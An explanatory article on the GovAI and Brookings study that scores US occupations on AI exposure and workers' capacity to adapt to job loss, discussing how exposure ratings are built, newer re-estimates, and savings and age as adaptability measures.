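# How well US workers could adapt to losing their jobs to AI: the GovAI and Brookings study

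## What the study asked and who made it

Most Americans in the occupations that AI could change the most are comparatively well placed to find other work if they lose their jobs, but about 6.1 million, mostly clerical and administrative workers, are not. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit that studies AI policy, reached this result in January 2026. They scored 356 US occupations on how well their workers could cope with losing a job, then compared those scores with an existing measure of how much of each occupation's work AI could speed up.

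"Comparatively" well placed means better placed than the typical US worker, because the scores rank occupations against one another. A laid-off software developer may still have a hard year. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge this in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (2026), a public summary they wrote with two colleagues at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The four write that few job changes after a layoff are easy or harmless to a worker's well-being.

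Economists had been estimating for years which occupations overlap most with what AI can do, and they mostly agree that the overlap is greatest in better-paid office jobs that require education beyond high school. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) say it is hasty to conclude from this that lawyers, programmers and analysts have the most to fear. Other economists have followed people who lost their jobs in layoffs and plant closings, and they find that the damage varies a great deal with a worker's savings, age, skills and location. Manning and Aguirre set out to combine the two lines of research. They ask who could find new work and who would struggle if AI displaces workers, but not whether it will.

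### The terms

A task is one piece of work within an occupation. The US Department of Labor keeps a database of tasks called O\*NET. The O\*NET OnLine page *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants, Except Legal, Medical, and Executive* lists about thirty, including answering telephones, greeting visitors, scheduling appointments, writing routine correspondence and ordering supplies.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that tracks jobs and wages, defines an occupation as a category of jobs that are alike in the work people do and the skills they have. An occupation is broader than a job title, so a department secretary, a staff assistant and an office assistant can all belong to the occupation with the thirty tasks.

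AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could help a person do much faster. The Washington Post's article on the study, reprinted in the Philadelphia Inquirer as *See which jobs are most threatened by AI*, gives the example of a teacher grading homework. Suppose an AI tool halves the grading time. The teacher might use the spare hours to prepare better lessons, or the school might decide it needs fewer teaching assistants. Exposure is the same in both cases. Manning and Aguirre took their exposure figures from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which defines exposure as a sign of potential economic impact "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects".

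Displacement means losing a job involuntarily because the employer no longer needs the work done, as when a firm abolishes a secretary's position. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a similar definition in *Worker Displacement* (2026), which counts people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their employer closed or moved, there was too little work, or their position or shift was abolished. By that count, 7.4 million people were displaced from 2023 to 2025. Displacement is therefore common in the US economy, with or without AI. The survey's list of reasons does not include technology.

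Adaptive capacity is how well workers could move to new work, and limit their losses, if they lost their jobs. Someone with a year's expenses in the bank and skills that many local employers want has more of it than someone with neither. Manning and Aguirre estimate adaptive capacity for each occupation from four things: workers' savings, their age, how well their skills carry over to other jobs, and how dense the job markets are where they live. Their score is narrower than the definition. As Manning and colleagues point out, it covers finding a new job and the pay in it, but leaves out harms such as insecurity or the loss of the meaning and identity that work gives people.

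The study also describes occupations, not individuals. Manning and colleagues illustrate this with two computer network architects. One is 30, lives in San Francisco and has worked across several industries. The other is 56 and has spent a whole career at one small IT company in a smaller market. The first would probably find work sooner, but their occupation's score of 99 out of 100 applies to both.

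The study uses the terms "percentile" and "quartile" throughout. A percentile is the value below which a given percentage of a group falls. In an example from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percentile Wages*, a quarter of an occupation's workers earn less than $15 an hour, so $15 is the 25th percentile. A quartile is one of the four equal parts made by sorting a group from lowest to highest and dividing it at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles.

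The adaptive capacity score is a percentile. Manning and Aguirre explain that a score of 75 (0.75 in the text of their paper) means that the average worker in the occupation has more adaptive capacity than 75% of US workers. They calculate the percentiles across workers rather than occupations, so an occupation with two million people takes up far more of the scale than one with fifty thousand.

In the study, an occupation counts as vulnerable if it is in the top quartile for AI exposure and the bottom quartile for adaptive capacity. The cutoff for the top quartile of exposure is 46%. Payroll and timekeeping clerks qualify, with an exposure of 50% and an adaptive capacity score of 15. An occupation whose workers would fare very badly after a layoff doesn't count if AI could barely speed up its tasks, so the label is a poor guide to which Americans have precarious jobs in general.

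### The authors and the versions

Manning and Aguirre alone wrote the research paper, which is dated 9 January 2026. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which circulates economists' papers before formal publication, issued it as Working Paper 34705. Manning is a senior research fellow at GovAI and also has a post at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group that put the paper on its own site on 21 January. Aguirre is a research assistant at GovAI and is also affiliated with the University of São Paulo.

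Manning is also one of the four people who devised the exposure measure, which dates from his time at OpenAI and the research organization OpenResearch. Reusing his own measure is not improper, and many others in the field use it too, but it means the 2026 study is not an independent check on the exposure figures. Any errors in those figures would also affect the study's list of vulnerable occupations.

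The Brookings summary came out on 21 January 2026. Manning and Aguirre wrote it with Mark Muro, a senior fellow at Brookings Metro, and Shriya Methkupally, a senior research assistant there. Muro and Methkupally did not write the paper itself, but Manning and Aguirre thank them in its acknowledgments for conversations and feedback. According to the Washington Post, Muro assessed what the research meant for policy. GovAI's page for the paper links to the Brookings piece as an "accessible summary".

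Journalists have often given Brookings all the credit. Route Fifty's *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds* (2026) describes the study as a Brookings Institution report and says Brookings measured workers' capacity to adapt. Gizmodo credited researchers from "the Brookings Institute" and listed union membership among the factors they looked at. Manning and colleagues do say that union membership can affect how job loss turns out, but they leave it out of their main score.

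Most people who know the study learned of it from the Washington Post. On 16 March 2026 the newspaper published an interactive chart by Kevin Schaul and Shira Ovide that plotted exposure against adaptability and let readers look up their own occupation. FlowingData (2026), a website about data graphics, featured the chart the next day.

The study also appears as chapter 8 of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2026 book from the University of Chicago Press. The abstract that the NBER shows for Manning and Aguirre's chapter matches the working paper's almost sentence for sentence, but it gives 300 occupations instead of 356 and 3.3 million vulnerable workers instead of 6.1 million, which can cause confusion. GovAI, Brookings and the Washington Post all use the 6.1 million figure. The 300 occupations cover 91.9% of the workforce and the 356 cover 95.9%, so a modest difference in coverage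 accompanies a near doubling of the number of vulnerable workers. That is a reason to treat 6.1 million as an estimate that depends on the data and method rather than as a direct count.

### No forecast of job losses

Manning and Aguirre state the main limit of their work: "predicting displacement is beyond the scope of this paper". They add that calling an occupation vulnerable does not mean its workers will inevitably lose their jobs.

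High exposure to AI doesn't necessarily mean that workers will lose their jobs, because AI can affect the need for workers in different ways when it takes over or speeds up a task. Economists who think of jobs as bundles of tasks distinguish three effects. AI can do work that people used to do, which lowers the need for them. It can make the product cheaper, so that customers buy more of it and employers need more of the remaining human work. And it can create new tasks that people do better than machines. If software now drafts all of an office's routine letters, for example, the manager might cut a secretary's post, take on more clients with the same staff, or ask the secretary to check the software's output and run projects. The outcome depends on things that a list of tasks doesn't include, such as how strongly demand responds to a lower price. Manning and Aguirre write that, at best,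 exposure may often be necessary for AI to displace workers, but it is not sufficient.

Nobody else had a reliable forecast either. When the Washington Post published its article, it could cite a Stanford analysis that found AI was probably already reducing young people's employment in software development and customer service, but also researchers at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, who had concluded nearly the opposite. Older forecasts were no more reliable. Forecasters once expected cash machines to eliminate bank tellers, and Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab at Yale told the Post that few people could have foreseen that electricity would create the job of elevator operator, or that buttons would later eliminate it. The article advised taking forecasts like this one "seriously but not literally". That is sensible, although "forecast" is the wrong word for a study that examines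 what would follow a job loss without estimating how likely one is.

Manning told Route Fifty in January 2026 that, going by history, technologies of this kind take several decades to deliver their full productivity gains, because institutions change slowly and people need time to learn when a new tool is reliable. None of the study's scores depend on how soon he expects the change.

Retellings tend to omit the disclaimer. Route Fifty described the 37.1 million highly exposed workers as people who "so risk job loss", which treats a measure of tasks as a measure of danger. The Philadelphia Inquirer text opens by saying that web designers and secretaries are more at risk than janitors, and a reader who stops there will assume that web designers and secretaries have similar prospects. Both are highly exposed to AI, but only secretaries score low on adaptability. A few lines later, the article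 predicts that most web designers will be fine and many secretaries will not. Even that is firmer than the research allows, because it leaves out the condition that these workers lose their jobs. Manning and Aguirre found that web designers who lost their jobs would be better placed than most American workers to recover, and that secretaries who lost theirs would be worse placed than most.

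## How an occupation's exposure to AI is scored

The study gives secretaries an exposure score of 59% and web designers a score of 68%. Both figures come from ratings that Eloundou and colleagues collected in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. For each task in the O\*NET database, they asked whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time the task takes.

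### Rating the tasks

A task is E1 if a person using only a language model could finish it in half the time or less, with no loss of quality. Quality counts as equal if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. A task is E2 if a person could save that much time only with software built on the model, such as a program that connects it to a company's own records. Tasks that need AI to handle images are also E2. All other tasks are E0.

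Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because raters could easily interpret it, and set it fairly high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. The threshold discards information about how much time AI could save. A task that AI could shorten by 40% adds nothing to an occupation's score, and a task that AI could do entirely by itself adds no more than one it could shorten by half.

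The researchers labeled the activities that clearly required physical work or dexterity, and contractors who had already reviewed the output of GPT models for OpenAI labeled the rest. An early version of GPT-4 separately rated every task. On the combined measure that the 2026 study uses, the human and GPT-4 ratings agreed about 66% of the time. Their overall scores were closer, averaging 30% per occupation from the human raters and 34% from GPT-4.

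The contractors knew language models well but didn't necessarily know the jobs. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that good labels would have to come from people who do the work or know it in depth. The human raters also mostly judged general activities without knowing which occupation they belonged to. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" applies both to casino cashiers, who handle cash in person, and to online merchants, who do everything on a computer. The researchers collected extra labels where disagreement was large.

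### A ten-task example

An occupation's score is E1 + 0.5 × E2, where E1 and E2 are the shares of its tasks with each label. E2 tasks count half because someone has to invest in the extra software before it saves time.

For example, a hypothetical office job has ten tasks. Three are E1: writing routine letters, proofreading and summarizing meeting notes. Five are E2: scheduling appointments, ordering supplies, updating customer records, processing invoices and routing phone calls. The last two, greeting visitors and sorting the mail, are E0. The job's score is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55, or 55%, which is above the study's 46% cutoff for high exposure.

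That calculation weights the ten tasks equally. O\*NET marks some tasks as core to an occupation and others as supplemental, and Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. If greeting visitors and sorting the mail were supplemental and the other eight tasks were core, the score would rise to 61%. The weights don't depend on how long a task takes, so a core task that fills most of the day counts the same as one that takes ten minutes a week.

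The score can therefore be lower than the share of tasks that AI could speed up. The job in the example scores 55%, though AI could speed up eight of its ten tasks, five of them only with added software. Very different jobs can also get the same score. A job with ten E2 tasks scores 50%, and so does a job with five E1 tasks and five E0 tasks. AI could eventually change everything the worker does in the first job, while half of the work in the second would stay as it was.

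### Why exposure is not the same as demand for workers

Economists have found that the difference between those two jobs matters for employment. Dimitris Papanikolaou (2025), a finance professor at Northwestern University, raised the issue in *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"*, a published comment on an earlier version of the study. His main objection is that we can't tell from a high exposure score whether employers will want fewer workers.

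He contrasts telephone operators with economists. Connecting calls was most of an operator's job, so when automatic switching arrived, phone companies needed far fewer operators. Filing expense reports is a small part of an economist's work. If software files the reports, an economist has more time for research and becomes more productive. Employers may then want as many economists as before, or more.

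The reasoning comes from a model in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025). In the model, AI replaces labor in particular tasks, and workers move their time to the tasks that remain. Demand for an occupation falls as the average exposure of its tasks rises. For a given average, demand falls less if the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can shift their effort to the others. If AI makes the whole firm more productive, the firm may grow and hire more people, including in exposed occupations.

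Hampole and colleagues tested the model on US firms from 2010 to 2023. They used the résumés of employees who build AI systems to identify how each firm used AI, then matched those uses to O\*NET tasks. Because firms that adopt AI may differ from others in many ways, the economists used differences in adoption that came from where firms recruited. Some firms had long hired from universities that later produced many AI graduates, which made AI cheaper for them to adopt and had little to do with their prospects.

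The results fit the model. When an occupation's average exposure was one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values typically spread) higher, its share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5% over five years. A similar increase in concentration raised the share by about 7.5%. AI adoption also made firms grow faster. Within firms, employment in highly paid, highly exposed occupations fell by about 3.1% relative to the lowest-paid, least exposed ones, but faster growth at the firms that employed them slightly more than offset this decline.

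Business, financial and engineering jobs lost nearly 2% of their employment share over five years. AI could do few of the tasks in food preparation jobs, but those jobs also lost share because restaurants and similar employers adopted less AI and grew more slowly.

So demand could fall, hold steady or rise in an occupation with a high score. The formula E1 + 0.5 × E2 is an average that leaves out how concentrated the exposure is and how much employers will grow. The study would treat the two invented jobs that score 50% the same, though under the model the one with all ten tasks exposed is probably in more danger.

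The size of these effects is harder to apply to today's AI. The data end in 2023 and mostly reflect older kinds of machine learning. Hampole and colleagues also measured AI that firms had adopted, whereas Eloundou and colleagues estimated what AI could do. Hampole and colleagues expect the same forces to operate with generative AI, which seems reasonable, but the balance between them could differ. A tool that handles one kind of prediction leaves workers plenty of other tasks to move to, but a general-purpose agent may leave a clerk very few.

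Papanikolaou notes, however, that even if demand for an occupation rises, the people already in it can lose their jobs, because the new tasks may require skills they don't have. He gives the example of computers, which raised productivity overall but hurt workers who could not learn to use them. Younger recruits may fill the new positions while experienced workers leave, so rising employment in an occupation doesn't prove that its current workers are safe.

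### What has changed since 2023

The 2023 raters judged a chatbot that produced text and code. Current systems can also browse the web, fill in forms, edit spreadsheets and manage a calendar. In the ten-task example, scheduling and ordering might move from E2 to E1 if an AI agent had access to the worker's calendar and the supplier's website. The score would then rise from 55% to 65%, even though the job had not changed.

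In *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), Lund, Euyang and colleagues, researchers at the AI company Cohere, estimate that the best models' results on a broad index of AI capabilities rose by 26% between GPT-4 and mid-2026. That percentage doesn't translate into a share of tasks, but it shows how dated the ratings are. The researchers mostly criticize how others use the scores, arguing that policy researchers keep building on the 2023 figures while newer measurements stay within the research community. They count the adaptive capacity study among the work that uses the old scores, but consider it more useful to policymakers than exposure scores alone.

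Rerunning the old test with newer models doesn't solve the problem, because the models disagree. Lund and colleagues describe an experiment in which the economists Michelle Yin, Hoa Vu and Claudia Persico gave the 2023 rating instructions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) reports that the three averages ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 and that the models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels. GPT-4's average in 2023 was about 0.35. At least one far more capable model therefore rated AI as less useful than GPT-4 had, so any exposure score depends partly on the rater.

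The most detailed re-estimate is *Who Counts as Exposed?* by Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They had seven openly available models rate every O\*NET task again, this time assuming an AI agent that can use a web browser and ordinary office software. They also gave the models news reports and research about AI, and information about working conditions in each occupation. They released one version that weights the seven models equally and another that weights them to fit how people actually use Claude, Anthropic's AI system.

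The fitted version puts 30.1 million US workers in occupations with scores above 50%, compared with 36.2 million under the 2023 ratings. It would be wrong to conclude that AI has become less relevant to work. The new raters gave E1 labels about as often as GPT-4 had, or more often. They were much less willing to give E2 labels, which rest on software that nobody may have built yet. The count therefore depends heavily on how much credit E2 tasks get:

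| Credit for E2 tasks | 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings, simple average | 2026 ratings, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

*US workers in occupations that score above 50%, from Mouchel and colleagues. The E2 category here includes tasks that depend on images.*

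Mouchel and colleagues argue that the right amount of credit depends on what the score is for, so no data can determine it. E2 tasks might get little credit in a score meant to show which jobs AI could change this year, but a lot in one used to plan training programs for the next decade.

The adaptive capacity study defines high exposure as the top quarter of the workforce, so the order of occupations matters more than the totals. If every score fell by the same amount, the same occupations would still be in that quarter. When E2 tasks get half credit, the fitted 2026 scores rank occupations in nearly the same order as the 2023 scores, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order). With no credit, the correlation drops to 0.54.

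Some occupations' scores change a lot even at half credit. In the fitted version, market research analysts rise from 50% to 89% and paralegals from 53% to 86%, because an agent can now do much of their research and document work without special software. Court reporters fall from 96% to 21% and general pediatricians from 48% to 5%. Mouchel and colleagues told the models to label each task by its most time-consuming part, which lowers the scores of work that must be done in person or in real time.

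The new figures are not necessarily more accurate than the old ones. The seven models are fairly small and may underestimate what larger systems can do. The fitted version also gives about half the total weight to the most conservative model. When the researchers removed the news and workplace information from the instructions, the simple average put 69.0 million workers above 50% instead of 39.0 million.

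### Measuring what people use AI for

In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic introduced observed exposure, a measure based on how people use AI instead of its potential uses. It counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues had rated it E1 or E2 and people used Claude for it often enough at work. Tasks that people hand over to Claude completely get full weight, and tasks they do together with Claude get half. Each occupation's score depends on how much time its workers spend on those tasks.

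Massenkoff and McCrory estimated that AI could in theory be used for 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, but actual use of Claude covered only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. Customer service representatives came second, and data entry keyers reached 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, were in occupations with no measurable use.

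A task can be suitable for AI and still not show up in the data. Authorizing drug refills is an E1 task, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it, possibly because of laws, missing software or the need for a human check. People may also use a competing product. Observed exposure is therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate of what AI can do.

Observed exposure does not independently test the 2023 ratings, because a task rated E0 cannot add to an occupation's score, however much people use Claude for it. Massenkoff and McCrory did find that 97% of the Claude use they could match to tasks involved work rated E1 or E2, which suggests that the ratings were broadly sensible. Manning and Aguirre cite a separate estimate that the 2023 scores have a correlation of roughly 0.67 with workers' actual adoption of AI, which is fairly strong but leaves many exceptions.

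Massenkoff and McCrory also compared both measures with the government's employment projections to 2034. Occupations with 10 percentage points more observed exposure were projected to grow 0.6 points less. The 2023 scores alone showed no such relationship, which supports Papanikolaou's point about demand.

Usage measures also depend on design choices. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) includes an exposure score built from ChatGPT use across 41 broad types of work activity. Almost every occupation scores between 27% and 40%, a range too narrow to distinguish a clerk from a programmer with much confidence.

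### Whether clerical work is still highly exposed

Under the 2023 ratings, administrative support has the highest average exposure of any major occupational group in the study, at 52.5%. It also ranks near the top in most of the newer evidence. Massenkoff and McCrory give office and administrative jobs a theoretical exposure of 90%, second only to computer work among the figures they highlight. Their figure is probably so much higher than 52.5% because they fully count tasks that need extra software.

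Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink reached a similar result by assessing how easily developers could train an AI system to do each task by itself through reinforcement learning, a method in which a model practices a task and receives a score for the result. Tasks suit this method if they are done on a computer and their results are easy to check. Office and administrative support ranked second among 22 occupational groups, behind computer and mathematical jobs. Data entry keyers ranked first out of 894 occupations, payroll clerks third and order clerks fourth. A high score on this measure is arguably worse for clerks than a high score from 2023, because it concerns AI doing the task alone rather than helping a person do it faster.

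The exceptions come from measures tied to current use. Office and administrative support is among the groups that drop furthest in Mouchel and colleagues' fitted version. Several clerical occupations also rank low on current AI use but high on potential exposure, according to a 2026 research review from Brookings. Clerks may be slower to adopt AI because their employers have not connected it to the systems clerks work in, and adoption could rise quickly once employers do.

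The case for high exposure is stronger for some clerical jobs than for others. Payroll clerks are just above the study's cutoff in the 2023 ratings but rank near the top for trainability. Secretaries score higher in those ratings, at 59%, but no secretarial occupation is among the ten most trainable. Besides documents and scheduling, they handle visitors, phone calls and whatever else comes up in an office, so whether they count among the most exposed workers depends more on which measure one trusts.

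## Savings and age as measures of adaptability

The rest of the study is about workers rather than their tasks. Manning and Aguirre chose the four measures in the adaptive capacity score because research on layoffs supported them and data were available for hundreds of occupations. The data for two of the measures, savings and age, come from Census Bureau surveys.

### How the study measures savings

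Manning and Aguirre use net liquid wealth, roughly the money a person could get at soon after a layoff. It is total wealth minus home, business and vehicle equity, and minus unsecured debt such as credit card balances. The definition comes from Chetty's *Moral Hazard vs. Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance* (2008), an economic study of people who had lost their jobs. Suppose a secretary has $110,000 of home equity, a car worth $15,000 and $15,000 in the bank, and owes $9,000 on credit cards. Her total wealth before debt is $140,000, but her net liquid wealth is $6,000. The definition does not subtract retirement accounts, so they presumably count as liquid, although people who withdraw from them early often pay a tax penalty.

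The figures come from the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), in which the Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample about their income and savings. Manning and Aguirre pooled the 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveys to get more respondents in each occupation, and used the median for each. They left out occupations with fewer than 15 respondents.

Fifteen people is a small minimum sample for estimating an occupation's median savings. The median of 15 people's savings is the eighth-highest value, and a 95% confidence interval for the true median would run from about the fourth-lowest value to the fourth-highest. Savings vary so much from person to person that this interval could stretch from almost nothing to tens of thousands of dollars. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge this weakness, noting that the Census Bureau designed the survey to represent the population, not each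 occupation. The problem is small for the 2.5 million office clerks but could be serious for the smallest occupations.

The study then converts each median, W, to log(max(W, 1)). The "max" replaces any median below $1 with $1, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. The table uses base 10 to make the pattern easy to see, but any other base would give the same final scores, because Manning and Aguirre later put all four measures on a common scale.

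| Occupation's median net liquid wealth | Converted value |
|---|---|
| −$5,000 | 0 |
| $0 | 0 |
| $500 | 2.7 |
| $5,000 | 3.7 |
| $50,000 | 4.7 |

Every tenfold increase in savings adds one point, so a rise from $500 to $5,000 in an occupation's savings counts as much as a rise from $5,000 to $50,000. This makes sense for a measure of how well people can cope, because the same amount of money helps more when savings are low. In a household that spends $3,000 a month, an extra $4,500 pays for another 45 days, which matters far more to someone with $500 than to someone with $50,000, which would already last over a year.

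The formula works less well when savings are very low. An occupation whose typical worker is $5,000 in debt gets the same value as one whose typical worker has nothing. Going from nothing to $500 adds 2.7 points, more than the 2 points added by going from $500 to $50,000, although $500 would last the same household only five days. Manning and Aguirre reduce these distortions by replacing the most extreme 1% of values at each end with less extreme ones. That solves the problem only if occupations with a median near zero employ very few people.

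### Savings pay for a longer search, not a better wage

Nearly half of Americans who lose their jobs have no liquid wealth at the time, according to Chetty. People who receive higher unemployment benefits take longer to find work, and economists usually concluded that benefits weaken the incentive to look. Chetty suspected that benefits also let people without savings search under less pressure, when they might otherwise rush back to work because they need the money.

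Chetty used severance pay to separate the two explanations. Workers keep it however soon they find a job, so it does not reward them for staying unemployed. In a survey of people who had lost their jobs, those who had received severance pay, worth about $4,000 on average, were out of work for substantially longer. The effect was large in households with few assets and absent in the others. Chetty calls this evidence "not conclusive" because employers do not give severance pay at random, but the result held when he accounted for income, occupation, industry and time in the job. He also compared states that changed their unemployment benefits by different amounts. A 10% increase in benefits lengthened unemployment by 7% to 10% in households that were probably short of cash, and by much less in others. Combining the two sets of results, he attributed about 60% of the effect of benefits on time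 out of work to the cash itself.

A longer spell of unemployment can be a sign of adaptability. Chetty argues that people would choose to search for longer if they could borrow against future pay or insure themselves fully against losing a job. Mostly they can't, but savings partly substitute for those loans and insurance.

Savings also protect a household's standard of living. Manning and Aguirre cite Andersen and colleagues (2023), who found that after a job loss, Danish households cut their spending by 30% of the income they lost, or about $300 for every $1,000. Bank balances and other liquid funds accounted for half of the households' self-insurance. Denmark has a generous welfare state, so Americans may depend more on their own savings.

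The evidence that savings lead to better-paid work is much weaker. Card and colleagues (2007), whom Manning and Aguirre also cite, found that severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search for longer but did not raise their next wage by an economically significant amount. Longer unemployment benefits, which also give people more time to search, have had mixed effects on wages. Nine extra weeks of benefits raised wages in the next job by 0.5% in Austria, but longer benefits lowered them in Germany. Savings may do more to help people find secure jobs. Figueiredo and colleagues (2024) found that displacement made people 19% less likely to have a permanent job within a year, and that the drop was much smaller for workers who received a lump sum.

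Manning and Aguirre accept that there is little evidence that savings affect wages, so they justify the savings measure by steadier spending and greater job security instead. In the less careful Brookings summary, Manning and colleagues cite Chetty as showing that people with savings find better-matching jobs and people without them end up in worse ones. But Chetty measured how long people searched, and his basic model assumes a fixed wage. The summary also describes workers with high adaptive capacity as able to find new employment "quickly", though the research suggests that people with savings search for longer. An occupation can therefore score highly partly because its workers could afford a long period of unemployment.

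### Homes and second incomes

In his comment on an earlier draft, Papanikolaou objected that many households save mainly through housing. A measure that ignores housing could make a clerk who has nearly paid off her house look as poor as a renter with the same bank balance. He called leaving housing out reasonable, but suggested that Manning and Aguirre also try a score that included it. Their paper lists tests with different measures of age and skills and different ways of combining the parts, but none with a different measure of wealth.

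The researchers exclude home equity because it is hard to turn into cash and because owning a home may keep people from moving to where the jobs are. Chetty's results partly support this reasoning. He treated a mortgage payment as one sign that a household was short of cash, and found that households with a mortgage responded more strongly to unemployment benefits. A laid-off worker with a valuable house still has to make the monthly payment, and may find it hard to borrow more without a salary.

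That argument does not apply to people who own their homes outright, because they have no mortgage payment and the same savings last them longer. Many of them are older, so the savings measure probably understates how well some older workers could cope. A second income in the household also helps. Chetty used it as another sign of whether people could get by without a paycheck, but it is not part of the adaptive capacity score. If secretaries are more likely than janitors to have a working spouse, for example, the score won't reflect that advantage.

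### Why older workers lower the score

The age measure is the share of an occupation's workers who are 55 or over, according to the 2024 American Community Survey. A higher share lowers the score. The survey is much larger than SIPP, so the age figures are probably more reliable than the savings figures. But they are cruder, since a 54-year-old counts the same as a 24-year-old.

Research on displaced workers gives good reason to expect that losing a job is harder after 55. Manning and colleagues cite Farber (2017), which found that people aged 55 to 64 who lost jobs during the Great Recession were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work afterward than people aged 35 to 44. Some of them may have retired by choice, so the gap probably overstates how many wanted a job and couldn't get one. Couch and Placzek (2010) found that older displaced workers also lost more than twice as much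 in earnings as younger ones.

Manning and Aguirre give two main reasons why older workers adapt less easily to losing a job. They have spent longer building up knowledge of one occupation, much of which loses its value when they leave. They are also less likely to retrain, move house or switch occupations after a layoff. Moving seems to matter a good deal. In a study of mass layoffs by Gathmann and colleagues (2020), workers aged 51 to 65 were still 3.4 percentage points less likely to be employed four years later, while workers under 50 had lost almost nothing because they were more willing to move.

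Age may partly stand in for job tenure. Davis and von Wachter (2011) found that people who had been with an employer for a long time suffered larger losses, which could last up to 20 years. Such people tend to be older, but the age measure ranks a 57-year-old who changed jobs last year as less adaptable than a 45-year-old with two decades at one company, even though the 45-year-old may be in a worse position.

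Occupations with older workers score lower on age but often higher on savings, because older people have had more time to save. Across occupations, the share of workers over 55 and median savings have a modest positive correlation of 0.25. Financial advisors, for instance, have high savings, but Manning and Aguirre note that having older or more specialized workers lowers the scores of some well-paid occupations like theirs. Low savings may also do more harm late in a career. Gallo and colleagues (2006) found lasting symptoms of depression after job loss among older workers with below-median wealth. A score that averages separate measures of savings and age can't reflect the extra harm of being both old and poor.

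### What young workers have to lose

Under the age measure, adaptability falls only at older ages. Bartal and colleagues (2025) found instead that the youngest and oldest workers lose the most when they lose their jobs, and those in between lose the least. If they are right, an occupation full of people in their early twenties should score worse on age than one full of people in their forties, but both would get the best possible value in the GovAI and Brookings study.

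Earlier research on young workers is less clear. Kletzer and Fairlie (2003) found that displaced young men at first earned 18.3% less than they otherwise would have, and the gap narrowed to 9.1% after five years. In studies they reviewed, older workers had lasting losses of 10% to 18%. Other economists found that people who graduate during a recession can earn less for years. Young people's employment in occupations highly exposed to AI has recently fallen behind that of their peers in other jobs.

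Papanikolaou raised a related objection: young people have most of their earning years ahead of them, so a small cut in pay can cost them more in total than a large cut costs someone close to retirement. For example, a 25-year-old who earned $50,000 before a layoff and 10% less for the remaining 40 years of her career would lose $200,000. A 60-year-old who had the same salary and earned 20% less for five years would lose $50,000. The comparison depends heavily on how long the younger worker's loss lasts. If it shrank steadily to nothing over 20 years, she would also lose about $50,000.

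Manning and Aguirre make the same point about lifetime earnings in the January 2026 paper, and say that comparisons made at a single moment may understate what young people lose. They kept the over-55 measure because the evidence on older workers is better established. They also tested alternatives, including the share of workers under 25, and report that their broad findings held. Highly exposed occupations still tended to have more adaptive capacity, and the vulnerable workers were still mostly clerical. The Brookings summary acknowledges that the scores of individual occupations are more sensitive to such choices. An occupation with many workers under 25, for example, could score quite differently if youth counted against it.

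### When new technology helps an occupation but not its workers

Most of this research follows people after a layoff, whatever caused it. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of new technology directly in *Technology and Labor Displacement*. They linked US workers' earnings records from 1978 to 2016 to their occupations, then compared the text of important patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. They treated technologies whose patents resembled routine tasks as labor-saving, and those whose patents resembled nonroutine tasks as labor-augmenting, meaning that they make people more productive instead of replacing them.

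Both labor-saving and labor-augmenting technology reduced the earnings of people already in the job. The economists compared workers at the 90th percentile of exposure to a technology with workers at the median. Over five years, high exposure to labor-saving technology reduced earnings by 2.2% to 2.9%. Labor-augmenting technology raised an occupation's total pay by about 9% over a decade, mainly because employers hired more people. Yet it reduced existing workers' five-year earnings by 1% to 1.7%, while newcomers earned 2.4% to 4.1% more than similar workers already there. The result for newcomers is less certain, because the sample is small and people choose which jobs to enter.

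The losses from labor-augmenting technology fell mostly on older workers and on those who earned more than others in the same occupation and industry. Kogan and colleagues think this is because some skills are specific to one generation of technology. A senior bookkeeper might earn more than her colleagues because she knows the firm's accounting software especially well. When the firm replaces that software, the occupation may become more productive, but her knowledge of the old software is worth little.

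Manning and Aguirre cite the result on older workers to support their age measure, but they do not mention that losses from labor-saving technology were about the same at every age. Software that takes over routine office tasks is closer to the labor-saving kind. If AI affects clerical workers in that way, the share of them over 55 may be a poor guide to how much they will lose as a group.

The age measure could still be right despite this finding. Kogan and colleagues averaged over everyone exposed to a technology, including people who kept their jobs, whereas the adaptive capacity score concerns what happens after a job loss. The average loss could be the same for both age groups if younger workers lost their jobs more often but older workers lost more each time. Papanikolaou suggests something similar when he says that employers may consider seniority in choosing whom to lay off. Also,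 the oldest workers in the comparison were 45 to 55, so almost all of them would count as younger workers in the adaptive capacity score.

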